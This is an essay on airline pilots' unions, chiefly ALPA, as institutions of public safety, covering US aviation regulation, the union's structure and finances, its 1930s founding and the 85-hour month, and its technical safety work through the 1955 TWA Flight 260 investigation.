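# Airline pilots' unions as institutions of public safety

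## How airline safety is governed and where pilots' unions fit

An airline pilots' union is a labor organization that bargains with an airline over its pilots' pay, schedules and working conditions. In the United States and Canada, pilots' unions also do safety work that most unions don't. They send investigators to accident sites, help run confidential systems for reporting mistakes, lobby on safety rules, and help pilots with drinking or drug problems get treatment and return to flying. The largest, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), dates from 1931. It represents more than 80,000 pilots at 42 airlines in the two countries, according to AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In*, an October 2026 trade-press report.

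ALPA answers to its member pilots, who pay for it and elect its leaders. Passengers do neither, so it isn't obvious why regulators and accident investigators should give it a role in their work. Its record since 1931 can at least partly show how an organization that exists to serve its members came to hold public safety functions, and how far outsiders can trust its claims about safety. That record is hard to understand without some knowledge of who does what in American aviation.

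### Regulator, investigator, airline, manufacturer, pilot

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules for US civil aviation. It exercises much of its power through certification, the formal approval that a thing or a person meets the required standard. A manufacturer such as Boeing must get the FAA's approval for a new airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. An airline needs an operating certificate, and the FAA sets detailed conditions on how it may fly.

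Each pilot also needs the FAA's approval. An airline pilot holds a license (the FAA calls it a pilot certificate), which attests to skill and experience, and a separate medical certificate, which attests to fitness. An airline captain aged 40 or over has to pass a new medical examination every six months. The FAA can suspend or revoke a license, and it can refuse or withdraw a medical certificate. A pilot who loses either one can't fly for any airline, so the loss is much worse than being fired. The risk of that loss gives pilots a reason to keep quiet about an error or an illness. *Tiered Responsibilities and Vast Resources* (Perkinson, 2026), an article in ALPA's own magazine, reports that the union employs an aeromedical director whose office helps members get and keep their medical certificates.

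The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticize the regulator, and it admits unions, airlines and manufacturers to the fact-finding part of its work. It can recommend changes but not make rules, and the FAA or Congress decides whether to act on its recommendations. Much of the lobbying in aviation, by airlines and manufacturers as much as by pilots, is over whether those recommendations become rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets global standards, and an international federation represents pilots there.

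### What a captain can decide

Pilots like to quote a short US federal regulation, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR). It makes the pilot in command, who on an airliner is the captain, directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may depart from the general operating rules as far as necessary, but must send the FAA a written report if asked. *Who's the Boss*, a plain-language guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, compares this power to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail.

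The FAA (2010) explained in a legal interpretation of April 2010, however, that the rules written for airlines apply instead of that regulation where they are more specific. The airline rules divide the authority according to whether the aircraft has departed.

Before departure, the captain shares responsibility for planning, delaying or releasing the flight with a dispatcher, an airline employee on the ground who plans flights and follows their progress. Under the eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, each may sign the release only if both believe the flight will be safe, so either can hold the aircraft at the gate by declining to sign.

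In flight, the captain commands the aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the captain full control over the other crew members and their duties, "without limitation". The dispatcher monitors the flight and must cancel or replan it if either the captain or the dispatcher thinks it can't continue as planned. But a dispatcher who learns of an emergency must tell the captain, find out what the captain has decided, and record the decision. The FAA does not let the dispatcher declare an emergency against the captain's judgment. The dispatcher may act alone only when communication with the captain fails.

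A captain's authority in flight comes from federal regulation, and no executive at the airline has the legal power to take over the captain's decisions. An engineer or office manager, by contrast, has discretion that the employer grants and can withdraw, even in the middle of a decision. The captain also carries a personal risk that most employees don't, since the FAA can act against the captain's license for a bad decision.

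The captain's legal authority is fairly narrow. The airline is responsible for what the FAA calls operational control, and it chooses the schedules, the aircraft, the training and the number of pilots it hires. It also employs the captain, which leaves room for pressure. After Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California in January 2000, the NTSB recommended that the FAA instruct airlines to stop suggesting that a crew continue a flight for the sake of the schedule. An FAA advisory circular, which gives airlines guidance, cites that recommendation. The need for it is evidence that legal authority alone does not keep commercial pressure out of the cockpit.

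ALPA's leaders argue that the union supplies what the regulation leaves out. Jason Ambrosi, a Delta captain whom the union's board re-elected as president in October 2026, said that safety work and representation "go hand in hand" because strong contracts protect pilots who speak up when something is wrong (Vasile, 2026, *ALPA Elects National Leadership*). This is a plausible account of how a union could improve safety, but it is also convenient for a union president, because it implies that every good contract makes flying safer.

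### How a pilots' union works

US airline unions win the right to represent pilots one airline at a time. The pilots of an airline vote, and if a union wins, the National Mediation Board, a federal agency, certifies it as the only body that may bargain for them. When pilots at the cargo airline Western Global were considering such a vote, ALPA told them that if it won, it would create a local council for them and appoint interim representatives to prepare for negotiations until the pilots could elect their own.

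Exclusive representation means that the union's contract covers every pilot at the airline, including those who never joined. An older appeals-court ruling, reproduced on Justia, describes ALPA agreements at TWA, Northwest and Braniff that set the wages and hours of all pilots and required those who declined to join to pay the union a charge equal to its dues. In return, the law requires a union to represent everyone in the group fairly. Perkinson notes that local ALPA officers represent pilots whom the airline is investigating for disciplinary reasons. The union may therefore be defending a pilot while also helping investigators find out what went wrong on that pilot's flight.

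The Railway Labor Act of 1926, which Congress extended to airlines in 1936, governs all of this bargaining. It keeps the old contract in force while the two sides negotiate a new one, and it delays or bars most strikes. As a result, talks can last for years. Pilots at FedEx Express took five years to reach a tentative agreement, according to ALPA's *Air Line Pilot Magazine May 2026* (2026).

Pilots put up with this partly because they would lose so much by leaving. Each airline ranks its pilots on a seniority list by how long they have worked there. A pilot's place on the list largely determines which aircraft they fly, from which city, on which days, and when they can become a captain. Pay also rises with years of service. At Allegiant Air, a contract that pilots ratified in 2026 set hourly pay from $107.28 for a first-year first officer (the second pilot in the cockpit) to $320 for a captain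 in the twelfth year, according to AVweb's *Allegiant Pilots Ratify Contract With 40% Average Pay Raise*. Seniority generally doesn't transfer between airlines, so an experienced captain who resigns over an unsafe practice will usually restart near the bottom of another airline's list. Pilots therefore have strong reasons to stay and try to change their own airline, and a union is the obvious way to do that.

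ALPA is organized by airline. Pilots who share a home base belong to a local council and elect its representatives. The representatives from all of an airline's bases form a master executive council, which runs that airline's pilot group, appoints its committees and oversees its contract talks. ALPA's *What We Do* describes these groups as having considerable autonomy. The local representatives from all airlines make up ALPA's national board of directors, which is the union's highest authority and elects four national officers.

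Those officers are airline pilots, and their standing depends on their airlines. When Spirit Airlines closed for good on May 2, 2026, Sean Creed, a Spirit captain, had to give up his post as one of the four. *Executive Board Addresses Dues Return Offer, Dues Rate Reduction, and More* (Perkinson, 2026) recorded his departure and described the duties of Wendy Morse, the first vice president. Morse was both ALPA's national safety coordinator and the treasurer of its political action committee, the fund through which it gives money to candidates, although an outsider might expect those jobs to be kept separate.

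A professional staff of more than 400 people supports ALPA's elected pilots, according to *The Strength Behind Your Union* by Krieger (2026), the union's general manager. He added that the staff had trained nearly 1,500 pilot volunteers for the union's air safety organization in two years. These are the union's own figures, and the number of people trained doesn't measure what they went on to achieve, but few other labor organizations could field that many safety volunteers.

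Members' dues pay for ALPA's safety work. In the spring of 2026 the union charged members 1.85% of their wages, and its leaders had proposed a cut to 1.55%, which the board of directors was due to vote on that October. In 2024, by Perkinson's account, ALPA offered to return $50 million to members, about 16% of each pilot's dues for 2023. That implies that dues brought in roughly $310 million in 2023. Because dues are a percentage of pay, ALPA's income grows when pilots earn more and when airlines employ more of them. The safety work therefore has a secure source of money that doesn't depend on a regulator's budget or an airline's goodwill. But ALPA also has a financial stake in any rule that affects how many pilots an airline needs.

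### ALPA and the other unions

ALPA doesn't represent every American airline pilot. Pilots at American Airlines left it in 1963 and formed the Allied Pilots Association (APA), which had more than 16,000 members in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *American Airlines Pilots Urge Board to Take ‘Decisive Action’* (2026). The APA is about a fifth of ALPA's size and smaller than ALPA's pilot group at United (18,463, according to ALPA's *United Airlines*). Southwest's pilots have the Southwest Airlines Pilots Association, and pilots at the cargo carrier UPS have the Independent Pilots Association. The APA calls itself the largest independent pilots' union in the world, which would make both of these smaller. A few pilot groups belong to general unions, such as Allegiant's nearly 1,300 pilots, who are Teamsters.

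The unions cooperate on pay. Negotiators from the American and Southwest unions attended ALPA's annual bargaining meeting in September 2025 (Perkinson, 2025, *Pilot Negotiators, Elected Leaders Compare Notes at Industry Bargaining Roundtable*). They sometimes disagree on safety, and a 2026 dispute shows why "the pilots' view" shouldn't be treated as a single expert opinion.

In January 2025 a regional airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C., killing 67 people. ALPA responded by campaigning for a requirement that airliners carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the position signals of nearby aircraft and shows them to the crew. It wants the equipment built into the cockpit displays, with spoken and visual alerts. AVweb reported that ALPA opposed provisions in the House of Representatives' bill, the ALERT Act, that would let airlines use portable receivers instead. APA,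 the pilots' union at American Airlines, was more positive about the bill. Silva (2026), in *Statement from APA President First Officer Nick Silva on the ALERT Act*, "strongly applauds" its introduction and calls it a critical step forward. A legislator who asked both unions about the bill would have heard different advice, though their positions may be closer than they sound, since a union can welcome a bill and still dislike parts of it.

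### Members' interests and public safety

Pilots have a strong reason to care about safety because they are on the aircraft. Two pilots died in March 2026 in the Jazz Aviation Flight 8646 accident at New York's LaGuardia Airport. Perkinson reported that Ambrosi afterwards told ALPA's executive board that the union's founders had understood that nobody would stand up for pilots' lives if pilots didn't. Ambrosi was talking about protecting members, but passengers also benefit because they are on the same aircraft.

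The overlap extends to subjects that look like ordinary bargaining. The Allied Pilots Association's negotiators have treated sick leave, fatiguing schedules, and physical and mental health as one topic in their talks with American. That seems right, because a pilot who has run out of paid sick leave has a reason to fly while ill. A clause about benefits can therefore affect whether a sick pilot flies, so nobody can cleanly sort a union's demands into those for the public and those for its members.

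ALPA doesn't try very hard to separate its safety aims from its labor aims. *Our Constitution & By-Laws* lists the safety of scheduled air transport alongside members' rights and collective bargaining. ALPA describes its own importance generously, claiming a part in nearly every significant safety improvement in airline history and calling itself the world's largest nongovernmental aviation safety organization. Having a part in a reform is weak evidence of influence, since a union that lobbies on everything will have had a part in whatever passes. Fatal accidents, Congress, the NTSB, the airlines and better technology also influenced many of the same rules, and much of the readily available history comes from ALPA itself.

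Some of ALPA's safety positions deserve more trust than others. When the union accepts something its members dislike, such as closer monitoring of how they fly, self-interest doesn't explain it well. Its campaign to keep two pilots in every airliner cockpit is harder to judge, because the rule also protects its members' jobs and the union's income from dues. The argument may well be correct, but outsiders need evidence for it from people with no financial stake in the rule.

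## The 1930s: the founding of ALPA and the 85-hour month

ALPA began in secret. In 1930 David Behncke, a Chicago-based airline pilot, met five other pilots in a hotel there to plan a union. One of them later recalled that the airlines were getting together to cut pilots' pay. Organizers whom Behncke called "key men" then recruited colleagues under code names such as "Mr. A", because managers were known to fire union members. On July 27, 1931, the key men met in Chicago and formally launched the association, with the motto "Schedule with Safety". "Mr. A" lost his job at a division of United soon afterwards.

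Accounts of the founding differ. The Air Line Pilots Association's *A History of Achievement* (2011) says Behncke launched the union with 23 other key men, while Cohen's *David L. Behncke, The Airline Pilots, and the New Deal* (2000) gives him 12 companions. The Allied Pilots Association's *APA History* dates the public founding to April 1, 1931. ALPA's booklet states that more than half of the 24 men later died in aircraft accidents. Hopkins's *Flying the Line* (1982) reports that six of them were alive in 1981 and that nearly all of the other 18 had died in crashes.

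Those two statements agree, but ALPA published both. Hopkins was an academic historian whom the union invited to write its history, and he relied heavily on retired pilots' memories. He said nobody at ALPA interfered with his interpretation, and his bluntness makes that believable. He wrote that ALPA's main job had always been to get pilots a decent wage, and he called its contributions to the industry, including those to safety, "something of a by-product".

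Within six months, by Cohen's count, the new union had 450 members, about 65% of the pilots it could recruit. By then it also had a charter from the American Federation of Labor, the main national alliance of unions. Some pilots disliked the affiliation because they thought of themselves as professionals, like doctors, but Behncke wanted it for the allies it would bring him in Washington.

### Pilot pushing

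Pilots called it "pilot pushing" when a manager pressured them to fly against their own judgment. Airlines then earned most of their money by carrying mail for the government, and they wanted to be as punctual as the railroads. A pilot who canceled too often because of the weather could lose his job. Some airlines also paid cash to pilots who flew in marginal conditions, so a pilot who refused to fly looked timid after another had made it through. In 1928 Behncke had urged an earlier pilots' club to adopt the slogan "Don't overfly a brother pilot!"

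The practice was older than the airlines. The Post Office flew the mail itself until the late 1920s, and Hopkins estimates that a pilot who joined in 1918 had one chance in four of surviving until 1926. In July 1919, after 15 crashes in two weeks of bad weather, a pilot named Leon Smith refused to take off from a field near New York in fog, with visibility of about 100 yards. His supervisor, who was not a pilot, fired him and then the backup pilot, who had also refused. The other pilots had agreed beforehand that if one refused to fly, they all would, and they stopped work.

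The strike lasted four days and won the pilots half of what they wanted. The Post Office agreed to hire pilots as field managers, who would settle disputes over the weather by flying in it themselves. It took back the second pilot but never rehired Smith. Many Post Office airmail pilots later joined the private airlines, where they became some of Behncke's firmest supporters.

Fatigue was part of the same problem. In 1928 Northwest's pilots flew five trips a week between Chicago and Minneapolis–St. Paul, in aircraft that flew at about 83 miles per hour. They earned a flat monthly salary and had no limit on their hours. In 1931 the Commerce Department, which then regulated aviation, set a maximum of 110 flying hours a month. One TWA pilot's logbook shows that he flew every day in June 1932 and reached the limit on the last day.

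The managers had a case too. Hopkins concedes that some pilots were overly timid and slow to learn instrument flying, which would have let them operate safely in weather they were refusing to fly in.

### The Century Air Lines strike

The union's first big fight was about pay. Century Air Lines was a small company that flew passengers from Chicago to St. Louis and Cleveland. Its owner, the car manufacturer E. L. Cord, hoped to win a government mail contract by showing he could fly at about half the usual cost. In January 1932 he announced pay cuts of up to 40% for his pilots. In February he had armed guards meet them as they arrived for work, and a manager told them to resign and reapply at the lower rate. All 23 refused, and Century fired them.

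It failed as a strike almost at once. The country had perhaps 4,000 qualified commercial pilots and about 700 airliners and other commercial planes in service, and Century was flying its daytime schedule again within a week. ALPA charged every member $25 a month to support the strikers. The strikers told their story on a union-owned radio station and flew a rented plane alongside Century's aircraft to discourage passengers, but Cord kept operating.

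Congress could hurt Cord far more, because he needed its goodwill to get a mail contract. Representative Fiorello La Guardia of New York, a friend of Behncke's, argued that inexperienced replacements would endanger passengers and people on the ground. Cord replied with a pamphlet accusing the union of harboring communists. Congress reacted badly to it because more than half the strikers, according to La Guardia, had flown for the Army in the World War. In March two of the replacement pilots died in a crash while practicing night landings at St. Louis. Bookings collapsed, and in April Cord sold Century to the parent company of American Airways.

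ALPA gained a national reputation from the dispute, but the results were mixed for everyone else. The strikers didn't get their jobs back, although Behncke had found work for all of them by 1936. The union printed the replacements' names in its magazine so that no member would fly with them. It's hard to say Cord lost, because he took shares in the parent company as payment and controlled it within a year.

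La Guardia's safety argument was reasonable, and the crash seemed to confirm it. But the dispute had begun over wages, and paying Cord's replacement pilots well would not have made them more experienced. Behncke had learned that legislators who wouldn't intervene for highly paid pilots might do so for their passengers.

### Decision 83

The 85-hour month came out of a dispute over how to pay pilots as aircraft got faster. The Post Office had paid a base salary plus a rate for each mile flown, with more for night flying and dangerous terrain. Its pilots earned an average of $6,750 in 1925. The private airlines kept this system at first but dropped it one after another during the Depression, and several began to pay by the hour.

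Pilots and airlines were arguing over who would benefit from faster aircraft. A 600-mile trip takes six hours at 100 miles per hour and three hours at 200. With a flat hourly rate, the faster aircraft halves what the pilot earns for the trip, and the airline keeps the saving. With a mileage rate, the pilot earns the same for the trip and has three hours left to fly another one.

In August 1933 the industry proposed a code of wages and hours under the Roosevelt administration's economic recovery program. Cohen reports that it set a minimum of $250 a month for pilots and a maximum of 110 hours. (Hopkins says the airlines asked for 140 hours, but Cohen cites the code as printed at the time.) ALPA persuaded the government to leave pilots out of the code. The five largest airlines then announced that they would pay by the hour from October 1. ALPA threatened a national strike, and the National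 Labor Board, a new federal body for settling labor disputes, took the case.

The board held a hearing on October 4 and gave the problem to a three-member committee chaired by Bernard Shientag, a New York judge. The other members were Behncke and the president of American Airways. Shientag combined the two systems, and the board used his report to draw up its ruling in case number 83. The board issued Decision 83 on May 10, 1934, according to Cohen, who cites the original in the National Archives. ALPA dates the decision to 1933, the year of the dispute and the hearing.

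The ruling built a pilot's pay from four parts:

- a base salary;
- an hourly rate that rose with the speed of the aircraft, in steps from under 125 to over 200 miles per hour;
- a mileage rate for miles flown at speeds above 100 miles per hour;
- extra pay for flying over hazardous terrain.

It also limited pilots to 85 hours of flying a month, the figure that Behncke had been seeking.

The 85-hour limit reduced the most that a pilot could fly in a month by 23% from the federal maximum of 110 hours, which presumably left pilots less tired. It also created jobs. An airline with 9,350 hours of flying to cover each month needs at least 85 pilots if each can fly 110 hours, and at least 110 if each can fly only 85. The extra jobs mattered during the Depression, especially because faster aircraft would otherwise have let airlines carry the same traffic with fewer pilots.

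The third job was to protect pay, for which the 85-hour limit depended on the pay formula. With a flat hourly wage, a pilot who had been flying 110 hours a month would have lost almost a quarter of his income. Under Decision 83, his hourly earnings rose as aircraft got faster, so he could fly less without losing income. Cohen notes that by the end of the 1930s, airline pilots flew practically every mile fast enough to earn the mileage rate.

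A limit of 85 hours was very likely safer than one of 110. But the committee that shaped the ruling, made up of a union president, an airline president and a judge, was settling a wage dispute, not studying fatigue. The limit also covered only time spent flying, so a pilot could still have a very long day with waits on the ground. Unions and regulators later argued over this gap in disputes about duty time.

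### From ruling to statute

The National Labor Board had little power to enforce its rulings. When it ordered United to reinstate Behncke, whom the airline had fired in December 1933, Time wrote that the board had "nothing more potent than moral suasion". No airline applied Decision 83 for at least the first 30 days.

The ruling survived because of a political accident. In February 1934 Roosevelt canceled the airlines' mail contracts after a Senate investigation found fraud in how the government had awarded them. He told the Army to fly the mail instead, and five Army pilots died in the first week. Roosevelt needed a new law quickly, and Behncke supported him while most of the industry attacked him.

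According to the Air Line Pilots Association's *Celebrating 85 Years*, the union's lobbying compelled Roosevelt to press Congress to include Decision 83 in the Air Mail Act, which he signed on June 12, 1934. Cohen's research in government and union archives supports much of this claim. The original bill would have let the Secretary of Commerce set pilots' minimum wages and maximum hours. ALPA's lobbyist objected that a minimum set by an official tends to become the maximum. He proposed tying pilots' pay to the labor board's decisions, and Congress accepted the change. But Cohen also thinks that the scandal had left the airlines too weak to resist, and that Roosevelt and the bill's sponsor, Senator Hugo Black, were reacting to the Army deaths as well as to the union. Both men had come to see special protection for pilots as a matter of public safety.

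Even then two or three airlines went on paying less, citing a clause in the same act that allowed collective bargaining. ALPA then asked Congress to put airlines under the Railway Labor Act. A similar bill had died in 1932, when opponents pointed out that the railway law didn't deal with safety. In 1935 almost nobody objected. Behncke told senators that federal law made it a crime to delay the mail, so pilots needed a way to settle disputes without striking. An act of April 10, 1936, gave the National Mediation Board authority over airline disputes. ALPA signed its first contract, with American, in May 1939, and by July 1941 it had one with every major domestic airline.

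The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 required airlines to comply with both the railway law and Decision 83, and it let pilots bargain for more than the ruling gave them. The airlines' trade association had argued, with some force, that pilots who could now bargain collectively no longer needed an emergency wage ruling from 1934. Behncke had few good answers, in Cohen's view, but he was talking to legislators who admired pilots. Decision 83's formula was still the legal minimum for pilots' pay in 1971.

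### The Air Safety Board

Behncke also wanted the 1938 act to create an accident investigator independent of the Commerce Department. The department ran the airways and wrote the safety rules, so when it investigated a crash it was partly investigating itself. It had blamed pilot error for 16 of the previous 27 airline crashes. Both of Behncke's own engines had failed on a flight from Chicago in 1934, and he was sure the department would have blamed him if he had died. An independent board would protect pilots' reputations and find out more about why aircraft crashed.

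He made his case by citing the death of Joe Livermore, a Northwest pilot. In December 1936 Livermore landed at Missoula, Montana, in bad weather and sent his passengers on by train. His widow, Lorna, said in a deposition that his manager had telephoned and told him to bring the flight through or resign. Livermore flew home safely that night. Five days later he took off into a winter storm with a cargo of Christmas mail, and he and his copilot died in the mountains of Idaho.

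At a government safety conference in February 1937, Eddie Rickenbacker of Eastern challenged Behncke to prove that pilot pushing existed. Behncke got a Commerce Department official to read out parts of the widow's statement, which embarrassed the airlines. He then announced that Northwest had corrected its mistakes, offering to drop the subject in return for the airlines' cooperation on the new law. ALPA refused to help Lorna Livermore with her lawsuit against Northwest, but she won $37,500 in damages in 1939.

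Behncke's account of the case was incomplete. One of ALPA's founders, who also flew for Northwest, told Hopkins that copilots had complained about Livermore through the union itself. Livermore disliked flying on instruments and tended to abandon them too early, and several copilots had refused to fly with him again. He may well have been under pressure from his manager and also a danger to his copilot. ALPA was in a position to know both, but it publicized only the pressure from his manager, which helped its campaign.

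The campaign succeeded when the 1938 act created an independent Air Safety Board. Roosevelt's first appointee was Tom Hardin, an American Airlines pilot and ALPA's first vice president. Hopkins regards the Livermore case as crucial to this success and writes that pilot pushing was no longer an issue by the time of the verdict. That is too optimistic, because the NTSB was still warning about schedule pressure after the Alaska Airlines crash in 2000.

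The Air Safety Board lasted two years. In 1940 Roosevelt sent Congress a plan that moved control of aviation back to the Commerce Department and absorbed the board into a new Civil Aeronautics Board. ALPA says it lobbied against the plan, arguing that the department shouldn't both regulate safety and investigate accidents. It lost, and that same year its board of directors called for a new independent investigator. Congress created the NTSB in 1966. ALPA presents this as the fulfillment of its campaign, but after 26 years it is safe to say only that the union had been right early. ALPA had also begun to build its own technical expertise, starting with an airworthiness committee in 1939.

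## Volunteer committees, union engineers and certification rules

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) set up its Airworthiness and Performance Committee in 1939 and added two more committees in 1940, one for engineering and air safety and one for air traffic control and navigation aids. In 1944 it hired an engineer, Ted Linnert, to direct a new Engineering and Air Safety Department. According to ALPA, the department was to follow technical developments in the industry, work on regulations with the government and investigate accidents. By January 1948 the union employed at least one other engineer, C. F. Eck, who helped investigate a DC-3 crash near Washington.

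A full-time engineer could study design data and draft comments on regulations while the volunteers were away flying, but he needed pilots to tell him what was going wrong in service. In 1951 ALPA organized pilot-led safety committees and appointed safety representatives at each airline, which gave him that information more regularly. According to the Walter P. Reuther Library, a labor archive in Detroit, ALPA also recalled Behncke from the presidency that year, and Clarence Sayen succeeded him.

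Some evidence of the network comes from outside the union. SNAC, an online catalog of archives, lists the papers of William Betts, who was ALPA's central air safety chairman at Braniff and chaired a regional safety committee. Betts also helped ALPA's lawyers in hearings where the FAA accused pilots of violations. The same knowledge of procedures and equipment was useful for both kinds of work.

From 1953 an annual Air Safety Forum brought the safety volunteers together. The subjects that year included cockpit standardization, fire hazards, approach lighting, emergency evacuation and noise. Ernie Cutrell, a Pan American captain and ALPA member, had developed a system of approach lights that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted as a world standard the same year.

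The committees and engineers only advise ALPA's board of directors, which sets policy at the union's conventions. The Walter P. Reuther Library's *Guide to the ALPA Governing Bodies* (2022) lists the reports that delegates received at the 1956 convention. The longest was a 118-page study of turboprop and jet aircraft, almost twice the length of the president's report. ALPA was studying jets before U.S. airlines flew them, while Boeing was still developing its first jet airliner.

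A vote of pilots is an odd way to settle a technical question, though. The 1939 convention that created the airworthiness committee also demanded three pilots on every aircraft over 25,000 pounds and a fourth on flights longer than 1,500 miles. ALPA says it was worried about fatigue, which is believable, but the demand would also have created many jobs for pilots.

### The Air Safety Organization today

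Volunteer pilots lead the Air Safety Organization, the current safety structure of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA). According to the association's *ALPA History*, staff in engineering and air safety, government affairs, communications and law support them. The pilots know how airlines operate their aircraft, and the staff can follow a proposal through years of drafting and lobbying.

The organization covers more than accidents and aircraft. The Air Line Pilots Association's *ALPA Air Safety Awards* describes annual prizes for volunteers in safety, security, pilot assistance and "jumpseat" work. A jumpseat is a spare seat, often in the cockpit, that airlines let other pilots use. Deciding who may sit in a cockpit is a security question, but two recent winners received the prize partly for making jumpseats more accessible to their colleagues, which is a benefit for members even if the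 union counts it as safety work.

The winners' careers also show how pilots become specialists. Bill de Groh, who won the safety prize in 2011, had been an accident investigator and then vice chair of the safety committee for American Eagle's pilots. He went on to lead ALPA's group on aircraft design and operations, directed its aircraft performance programs, and chaired the corresponding committee of the international pilots' federation. Mark Rogers of United, the 2012 winner, had been working on dangerous goods since 1998. A volunteer who has followed a subject for more than a decade may well know more about it than an official who changes posts every few years.

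Formal training is much shorter. In September 2017, 21 safety representatives from 11 airlines took a four-day course in accident investigation, according to the Air Line Pilots Association's *ASO Trains Future Accident Investigators*. They learned how to reach an accident site, protect themselves from infection, work within an investigating agency's rules, get help from the association's own departments and represent the flight crew. The course director, Michael Wickboldt, a Spirit captain, told the class that their contribution was "the line-pilot perspective". That limit is sensible, because four days isn't enough time to learn technical work such as analyzing a failed rudder valve.

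Most volunteers continue to fly for a living. Pilots' unions generally free them for union work through an arrangement called flight pay loss, in which the airline takes the volunteer off a scheduled trip and the union covers the pay for it. The term "volunteer" therefore covers both pilots who give up a day off and pilots who do union work in place of a paid trip. ALPA pays its share of the cost from dues, which also fund bargaining, lobbying and legal defense.

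The dues cut that ALPA's leaders proposed in 2026 would reduce the union's dues income by about a sixth if pay and membership stayed the same. Safety work would then have to compete with the union's other work for a smaller budget.

### Flying with broken equipment

The rules on broken equipment are an example of how a complaint from pilots can become FAA policy. An airliner may legally carry passengers with some equipment out of order. For each type of aircraft, the FAA approves a master minimum equipment list of what may be inoperative and under what conditions. The list is reasonable in principle, because a large aircraft has backups for many systems and the spare part may be at another airport. But it also lets airlines put off repairs.

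A captain can decline to sign for a flight, but that affects only one departure, and the next captain may find the same fault still there. Fixing it across the whole airline, or every airline, requires someone who can collect complaints and take them to the FAA.

In 1986 ALPA members sent the FAA postcards describing abuses of the equipment lists. They had used the same tactic a year earlier to stop a manufacturer from getting federal funding for a landing aid that ALPA considered inferior. Such postcards can show that many pilots have seen a problem, but not how often it happens or how dangerous it is.

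ALPA therefore also formed a project team to work through the lists with the FAA and the airlines. For each item, whether a reading light or an autopilot, the team had to answer engineering questions about what else on the aircraft does the same job, how much extra work the failure gives the crew, and what would happen if a related system failed on the same flight.

ALPA credits the postcards with persuading the FAA to adopt four categories of equipment, A to D, which determine how long an item may stay broken. It also credits the project team's work for more than 100 FAA policy letters that made the treatment of many items consistent across fleets. The union kept pressing, and in 1999 it won a shorter limit on flying without an autopilot. In 2000 the FAA cut the limit for collision-avoidance equipment from ten days to three.

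This account comes from the union and includes little about what the airlines or the FAA contributed. But the campaign looks like one of the more trustworthy kinds, because stricter limits on broken equipment cost airlines money without requiring them to hire more pilots.

Some ideas began with a single pilot. After a passenger on his flight was seriously injured in turbulence, United captain Ray Lahr spent eight years pressing for a rule requiring "fasten seatbelt" signs in passenger cabins. The FAA approved it in 1981 after a petition from ALPA. Expensive equipment could take much longer, since ALPA could test and recommend it but the airlines had to decide that it was worth buying. ALPA adopted a policy in favor of head-up displays, which project flight information into the pilot's line of sight, in 1962, and its pilots tested one on a Douglas DC-9 in 1967. The displays came into widespread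 use only after Alaska Airlines installed them in its Boeing 727s in 1989.

In 1991 the FAA established the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, which gave ALPA a more regular place in rulemaking. The committee's working groups try to agree on recommendations for new rules and guidance. ALPA says it helped create the committee and has led some of the groups. Pilots who take part can object before the FAA publishes a proposal, when changes are easier to make. The FAA still decides what to do with the advice.

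### Captain DeCelles and the TWA crash

ALPA's best-known technical investigation concerned the crash of TWA Flight 260. On the morning of February 19, 1955, the aircraft, a twin-engine Martin 404, left Albuquerque, New Mexico, for Santa Fe. Air traffic control had cleared it to follow an airway north, but it flew toward the Sandia Mountains, whose upper slopes were in cloud, and hit them eight minutes after takeoff. All 16 people aboard died. The wreckage lay just below the crest, almost exactly on a straight line between the two airports.

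The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, a public crash database, summarizes the three reports that the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) then produced. In October 1955 the CAB blamed the crew for failing to follow the prescribed route and leaving the airway too low to clear the mountain. It said they had taken the direct course intentionally. Aviation Week (1955) headlined its coverage "Pilot Off Course, Hits Mountain". Both pilots were dead and could not dispute the finding, and the captain's widow received harassing phone calls and letters.

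The finding was controversial, and in August 1957 the CAB withdrew the statement that the direct course had been intentional. It left the probable cause unchanged.

Larry DeCelles, a TWA captain and ALPA member, thought the compass had misled the crew. A single fluxgate compass, which senses the earth's magnetic field electrically, supplied the heading on both pilots' gauges. Pilots had reported that such compasses could develop errors after a long banked turn. If this one did, both gauges would have shown the same wrong heading, and the pilots couldn't have discovered the error by comparing them. A crew could have turned onto what looked like the correct course and flown toward the mountain.

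ALPA gave its evidence to the CAB in October 1958. Six weeks later, investigators went back to the mountain and remeasured the aircraft's heading at impact. They had originally used a magnetic compass and got 320 degrees. This time they used a sun compass, which local magnetism doesn't affect, and got 249 degrees.

The aircraft had approached the mountain on a heading of about 35 degrees, so the old figure implied a left turn of about 75 degrees before impact. The new figure implied a turn of about 145 degrees, close to a full reversal. The CAB concluded that the pilots must have suddenly realized how close they were to high ground and tried to escape.

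In January 1959 the CAB took testimony in Kansas City from ALPA, TWA and two equipment companies on a case it had already decided twice. ALPA and one of the companies, a division of Bendix, had both done engineering tests on the compass system.

The CAB released its third report in June 1960, more than five years after the crash. According to extracts in *1955 — Feb 19, off course TWA flight 260 flies into Sandia Mt*, the board now believed that the crew had meant to follow their clearance. They had set their radios for the correct route and checked the position of a reporting point along it. The aircraft had also crashed at about 9,000 feet, its planned cruising altitude, and the board found it "inconceivable" that a crew who knew the area would have chosen to fly directly to Santa Fe at that height. Aviation Week (1960) reported the change as "CAB Revises Earlier TWA Crash Report".

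The new probable cause was a deviation from the prescribed route "for reasons unknown". The CAB accepted that it could not disprove ALPA's theory. It agreed that a compass error might explain why the aircraft first headed toward the mountain, but not that the error explained the whole flight. The pilots had other instruments, and in the board's view they should have noticed the error before they reached the mountain.

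DeCelles got the CAB to drop both its accusation that the route was deliberate and its original finding of cause. But the board never found that the compass had failed, and it never fully cleared the crew. ALPA goes further, saying his work proved that the probable cause was a compass malfunction and not the pilots' negligence. It also credits him with developing instrument comparators, which warn pilots when duplicate instruments disagree. These can detect a bad compass only if the two gauges have separate sources.

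The case is a good argument for letting a pilots' union challenge an official finding. ALPA kept working on it because it wanted to protect dead members' reputations, when the CAB might have been content to leave the matter alone. The same motive gave ALPA less reason to ask why the pilots hadn't noticed that something was wrong, a question that still troubled the board.

### The standard "T" and the design of cockpits

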